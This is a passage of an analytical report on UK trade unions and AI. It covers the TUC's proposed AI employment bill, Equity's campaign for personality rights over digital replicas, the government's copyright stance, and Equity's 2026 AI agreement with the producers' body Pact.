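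The NUJ proposed an amendment to protect news photography and video. It feared that people would use the new rights to avoid legitimate scrutiny or stop photographers from documenting everyday life. A politician photographed at an embarrassing meeting, for example, might claim that a newspaper was using his likeness without permission. Equity's motion is about AI replicas, so it should not cover genuine photographs, but C10 had called for broader rights over artists' "personal image". The amendment would be a sensible safeguard if Parliament wrote the right broadly.

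It is not clear how Congress voted on motion 64. The Freelance's report from Brighton records a unanimous vote for Equity's other motion, on self-employment, but does not mention this one. Unions may have merged or withdrawn it before the debate, as the TUC's *Agenda Provisional Motions, Amendments and Nominations* (2026) allows. If it reached a vote, Congress very probably passed it, since Congress had supported personality rights the year before and the only published amendment accepted the principle. The 2025 commitment to personality rights did not depend on the result.

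### How much was Equity's doing?

Equity influenced the TUC's policy most on personality rights. The union was asking for these rights in April 2022. They do not appear in the 2023 or 2024 composites, and they entered C10 through Equity's motion. However, the TUC had already called for likeness rights in its manifesto, so the idea was not wholly new when Congress adopted it in 2025. Equity probably suggested that part of the manifesto, in which case it was influencing TUC policy before it submitted the motion.

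Equity deserves less credit for the principles of consent and payment. The Musicians' Union had brought more precise versions of both to Congress in 2023, when Equity had no motion in the AI composite. The Musicians' Union continued to argue for payment in the debates. In one, reported in the Morning Star's *TUC Congress backs more protections for musicians from artificial intelligence*, its delegate Robert Scott accepted that nobody could stop the adoption of AI, but called on AI companies to pay music creators for their material. In the same debate, Steve Bird of the NUJ wanted safeguards to help people tell what was real.

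The TUC's position on labelling probably owes most to Artists' Union England, the only union to sponsor all three composites from 2023 to 2025. Opposition to the copyright exception was more of a joint effort. It was one of Equity's four demands in 2025, but the NUJ also wanted an opt-in system, and writers and musicians had at least as much to lose as actors if developers could use published work freely.

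Moving C10 gave Equity a prominent role. Under the rules for the 2026 Congress, the mover of a motion speaks first and for up to five minutes, the seconder gets three, and only the mover has a right of reply. But a mover cannot decide which of a composite's demands the TUC will pursue hardest. The AI section of the TUC's *General Council Report 2026* (2026), published eleven months after the C10 vote, discusses copyright and the lack of a government AI bill but does not mention personality rights.

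## What has come of the bill and of performers' demands?

No government has adopted the TUC bill, and performers still have no personality rights. Equity has got further by bargaining. In November 2026 it agreed terms on AI with film and television producers, but they don't include explicit protection against AI training, which Equity had called a red line.

### The bill since 2024

The TUC published the bill five weeks before Rishi Sunak called a general election. His Conservative government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, so the bill had little chance of becoming law before the election. Mick Whitley's earlier bill had already lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in October 2023, a month before its second reading was due.

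Labour won the election and promised an AI law of its own, but that law was meant for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It was never likely to cover an employer that buys software to sift CVs. In August 2026 the TUC's General Council noted that the government still had no AI bill.

The Employment Rights Act 2025, Labour's main employment law, contains none of the TUC bill's rules on AI and no right to disconnect. From January 2027 employees will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years, which may help people who lose their jobs because of software. This change will not help performers who are workers but not employees.

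Another law from 2025, the Data (Use and Access) Act, made it easier for companies to take significant decisions about people entirely by computer. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them contest it and have a human review it if they ask. These safeguards apply whatever the person's employment status, so a self-employed narrator rejected by software could use them, though the TUC bill would not have protected her. But they don't apply if a human has any meaningful part in the decision, a limit the TUC bill does not have.

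The government's closest commitment to what the bill covers is a promise to consult on surveillance technology at work. In its July 2026 evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, the TUC was still looking forward to that consultation. It also asked the government to legislate for the bill's main provisions, including workplace assessments, human oversight of high-risk decisions and stronger data rights.

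### Objections, and the TUC's newer argument

At least one large law firm, Linklaters, had treated the bill as fairly modest. Employers could still object to the cost. A company with several AI systems might have to assess each one and consult staff about it every year, and the power to exempt microbusinesses would help only the smallest firms. The TUC's evidence does not estimate this cost.

The TUC answers a broader objection, that involving workers slows innovation. It argues that employers are using AI widely but not deeply, and that the promised productivity gains have not arrived, largely because employers leave staff out of decisions about new tools. Staff know which tasks a tool can do and can spot errors that a board or software supplier would miss. The TUC quotes a 2025 Microsoft report that links worker involvement in designing AI to higher productivity and satisfaction.

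This is a reasonable case for consultation but a weaker one for a legal duty to consult. If consulting staff makes AI more productive, employers already have a reason to do it. The TUC needs to argue that many boards will chase quick savings instead, but it makes this point only in passing. Some of its evidence is also dated, such as a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI than without. The developers used tools from early 2025, and coding models had improved a great deal by July 2026.

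The bill is now part of a larger programme. In August 2025 the TUC published a five-part strategy, *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, which it summarised for the committee. The TUC wants workers to help govern publicly funded research, and public services to develop their own AI where they can. It also wants the government to support people whose jobs change, and to give workers a third of the board seats at companies with more than 250 employees. In the fourth part, on regulation, it calls for the bill to become law.

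The third part may matter more to Equity. The TUC says the Employment Rights Act has strengthened collective bargaining, and that the government should now extend statutory bargaining to new technologies and AI. This would go further than the 2024 bill, which requires employers to consult but not to get anyone's agreement.

The TUC also says creative workers are especially vulnerable. It cites a survey of 10,000 of them in which 32 per cent of illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI, and 86 per cent of authors said it had already reduced their earnings. Both figures rely on workers' own accounts of why they lost work, and neither covers actors. The TUC wants the competition regulator to challenge dominant firms whose contract terms let them exploit creative material. That might help someone like Leonor Lemee, who lost a job because she would not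 sign away her voice. The TUC does not ask for personality rights in this evidence.

### Copyright and likeness

In its 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government gave up its preference for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. This was a partial win for the unions, which had also wanted an opt-in system. The government proposed only to explore the options on likeness.

The government seems to accept much of Equity's description of the problem. According to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), a government report found that British law provides no general right to a person's image. The report also found that authorised replicas can cut producers' costs and earn money for performers, while unauthorised ones can take work away from them. Equity argues much the same when it asks for a right that performers could license.

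In May 2026 Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, told the Morning Star he was "very confident" that the government was serious about personality rights. By the autumn Equity was campaigning for them again. At Labour's conference that September the television personality Georgia Harrison described how someone had put private video of her online without her permission. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised a future in which abusive content would be "removed forever". Equity welcomed the pledge and asked Nandy to go further by introducing personality rights.

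A law against abusive images could leave out most of what performers complain about. For example, a publisher that clones a narrator's voice to make and sell a cookery audiobook has taken her work, but nobody would call the recording abusive.

In November Equity followed up with an open letter to Nandy on the TUC's petition site. The text appears in Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*. The letter had ten signatures on 19 November and 5,000 on 25 November. Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen were among the actors who signed, according to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

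In the letter, Equity asked for rights over a person's voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. It claimed that there are no protections against digital replicas, an overstatement that its motion to the TUC had avoided. Equity also wrote at length about sexualised videos of women and fake videos of politicians, which is probably good politics, since few voters are performers. But ministers could address much of the letter's argument by acting only against malicious deepfakes and leaving commercial cloning for later.

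### Two and a half years of talks with Pact

Equity also pursued performers' demands through its agreements with Pact, the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television. These set minimum pay and conditions for performers, including in contracts with streaming companies such as Netflix, Apple and Disney. Fleming has said that 90 per cent of British film and television is made under these agreements.

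Equity had submitted its claim for new agreements by mid-2024, soon after the TUC published its bill. A year later Pact had still not made a counterproposal on AI, according to Televisual's *Actors call on Pact for AI protections*. Equity organised an open letter from actors before a meeting on 25 June 2025. The broadcasting news site 4rfv quoted the actors' warning that they would reject any deal without "key protections" over the use of their personal data to train AI and create AI-generated performances.

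In December 2025 Equity held an indicative ballot, which tests opinion but has no legal force. The union asked film and television members whether they would be prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. The ballot was open to 7,732 actors, stunt performers and dancers who had worked under the agreements since 2021. Turnout was 75.1 per cent and 99.6 per cent voted yes, according to InPublishing's *Equity announces indicative ballot results on AI protections for performers*.

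The result did not entitle anyone to refuse a scan. Equity would have needed a statutory ballot for that, and it said it would hold one if Pact did not improve its offer. It is also easier to say yes in a poll than to refuse a scan on a film set with the crew waiting. Still, this was the first time Equity had balloted everyone in this part of its membership, and three quarters of them replied.

Pact sent new wording on AI late on 19 January 2026, the day of Equity's deadline, according to BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026). Eighteen months of talks before the ballot had ended in stalemate, so the threat of action very probably prompted the new wording.

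Equity then raised its demands in response to events in the United States. On 4 June members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, approved a new agreement with the Hollywood studios, with 91 per cent voting in favour. A note by the law firm Wiggin, *AI and the creative industries* (2026), lists some of the agreement's AI terms. They cover replicas made without a scan, require consent before a producer uses a replica to dub a performance into another language, and oblige producers to guard replicas against unauthorised access and copying. The studios also committed to strongly favour human performances over synthetic ones. Fleming called this a global minimum standard, and Equity told Pact that Equity members would accept no less, according to The Canary's *Equity congratulates SAG-AFTRA and says AI standards must become UK benchmark* (2026).

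Four days after the American vote, Equity's members in Wales approved a smaller deal for programmes commissioned by S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI* reports that every vote cast was in favour and that the deal bars producers from digitally recreating or reusing a performer's voice, likeness or performance without prior informed consent and suitable safeguards in the contract. Equity later described the Pact terms as the first collective AI protections in British film and television, according to C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026). The S4C deal came five months earlier, so the claim is wrong unless Equity meant agreements covering the whole country.

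### The November 2026 offer

Equity and Pact announced their deal in mid-November. The fullest published account of the AI terms is a Guardian report that EconoTimes summarised:

- **Consent:** a performer would have to give permission for each project that uses her digital replica.
- **Payment:** producers would pay her when they use it.
- **Security:** producers would limit access to people with a legitimate business need.
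- **Strikes:** producers could not use a replica during a strike if its use requires the performer's consent.
- **Training:** the offer does not establish explicit protections against using performances to train AI.

Equity has also mentioned safeguards that "prioritise human creativity", but without giving the wording.

Suppose a producer scans a stunt performer for a television series and later wants to put his replica in a sequel. Under these terms, the producer would have to ask him again and pay him again. One respondent to Equity's 2022 survey had found that a production company could reuse a body scan in related media. The consent clause addresses that problem. The clause on strikes also protects the union, since producers could otherwise keep filming with replicas of the strikers.

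The gap on training is serious. The actors had said in 2025 that they would not accept a deal without protections on it, and Equity had asked for informed consent during the talks, but the union then recommended an offer that leaves the question open. A producer might claim that it can license its recordings to an AI developer, and performers would have to rely on data protection law, their existing rights in recordings and whatever else their contracts said. The rules on replicas would not help against a system trained on thousands of performances, which could compete with actors without recognisably copying any of them.

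Equity may have judged that it could not get more. Fleming called the terms "the best AI provisions in the business" in a statement published in *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026), but this claim is hard to check until the full text is public.

The deal takes effect only if members accept it. Almost 8,000 of them could vote between 16 and 30 November, and if they agreed, it would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. It is not yet clear how they voted. A rejection would be surprising, because the union recommended the offer and it includes large pay rises. Minimum fees would go up by 24 per cent over three years for films with budgets above £50 million, and by 9 per cent for television. Members were voting on the whole package, so a yes would not prove they were happy with the AI terms.

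If members accept, the protections will still depend on contracts. British law presumes that a union and employers do not intend a collective agreement to be legally binding, but a performer can enforce its terms once they are part of her own contract. She could then sue a producer that used her replica without asking. The agreement would not help her against a company that had copied her voice from a broadcast, because she would have no contract with that company.

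### Would access to workplaces do more than a law?

In May 2026, at Equity's conference in Durham, Fleming said that measures in the Employment Rights Act to give unions greater access to workplaces would be "more impactful" than technically complex legal frameworks for AI. Apart from the two quoted words, this wording follows the paraphrase in Morning Star's *Tax reliefs for AI companies with union agreements ‘potentially transformative’* (2026). He did not name the TUC bill, but it is complex enough to fit the description.

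The Act lets unions seek access to workplaces, in person or online, to meet, recruit and represent workers. It does not mention voice cloning or casting software. Fleming presumably reasoned that a union with enough members can negotiate rules on these things itself, and the dispute with Pact supports him. Over three quarters of the artists working under the agreements belonged to a union, by his account, so a threat to refuse scanning was credible. The union can also reopen the terms every few years as the technology changes, whereas Parliament might not return to an AI law for a decade.

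He also suggested at the conference that the tax reliefs the government already gives video game companies should depend on using a union agreement, which he said could be "potentially transformative". That would also need government action, but Equity and the companies, rather than ministers, would define a digital replica and decide what a fair payment was.

The TUC bill takes a different approach, but in unionised workplaces it would mostly help with the same work of bargaining. A union that can read an employer's risk assessment and request data on its members has much more to bargain with. The bill's consultation duties would be more useful where a union is active, because elsewhere the employer would consult representatives with less training and support. Fleming also complained that individuals can enforce data protection law but unions have no "collective tool". The TUC asks for something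 very like one in its evidence. It wants the regulator to support collective data rights so that unions can help workers control their data.

Fleming does support legislation on personality rights, which would need rules on licensing, takedown notices, compensation and news photography, and would not be simple. Equity's conference voted unanimously for new rights over digital replicas after Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, told delegates that their demands for legal protection were "so important".

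Equity and the TUC could still disagree over priorities. Ministers have limited time for employment law, and if they asked the unions to choose, Equity would have good reason to put access or personality rights ahead of the TUC bill, which does little about replicas. The TUC would find that harder, because it also campaigns for people in workplaces with no union, and most private-sector workers do not belong to one. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software may wait years for a collective agreement, but the bill would let her ask for an explanation straight away.

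Bargaining also cannot fully protect performers. Access to workplaces will do little for narrators who record alone at home, and Equity could not get explicit terms on AI training even though 99.6 per cent of voters backed it. David Holt could not have negotiated with Uberduck before he found that it was offering his voice, and only Parliament can give performers a right against such companies.
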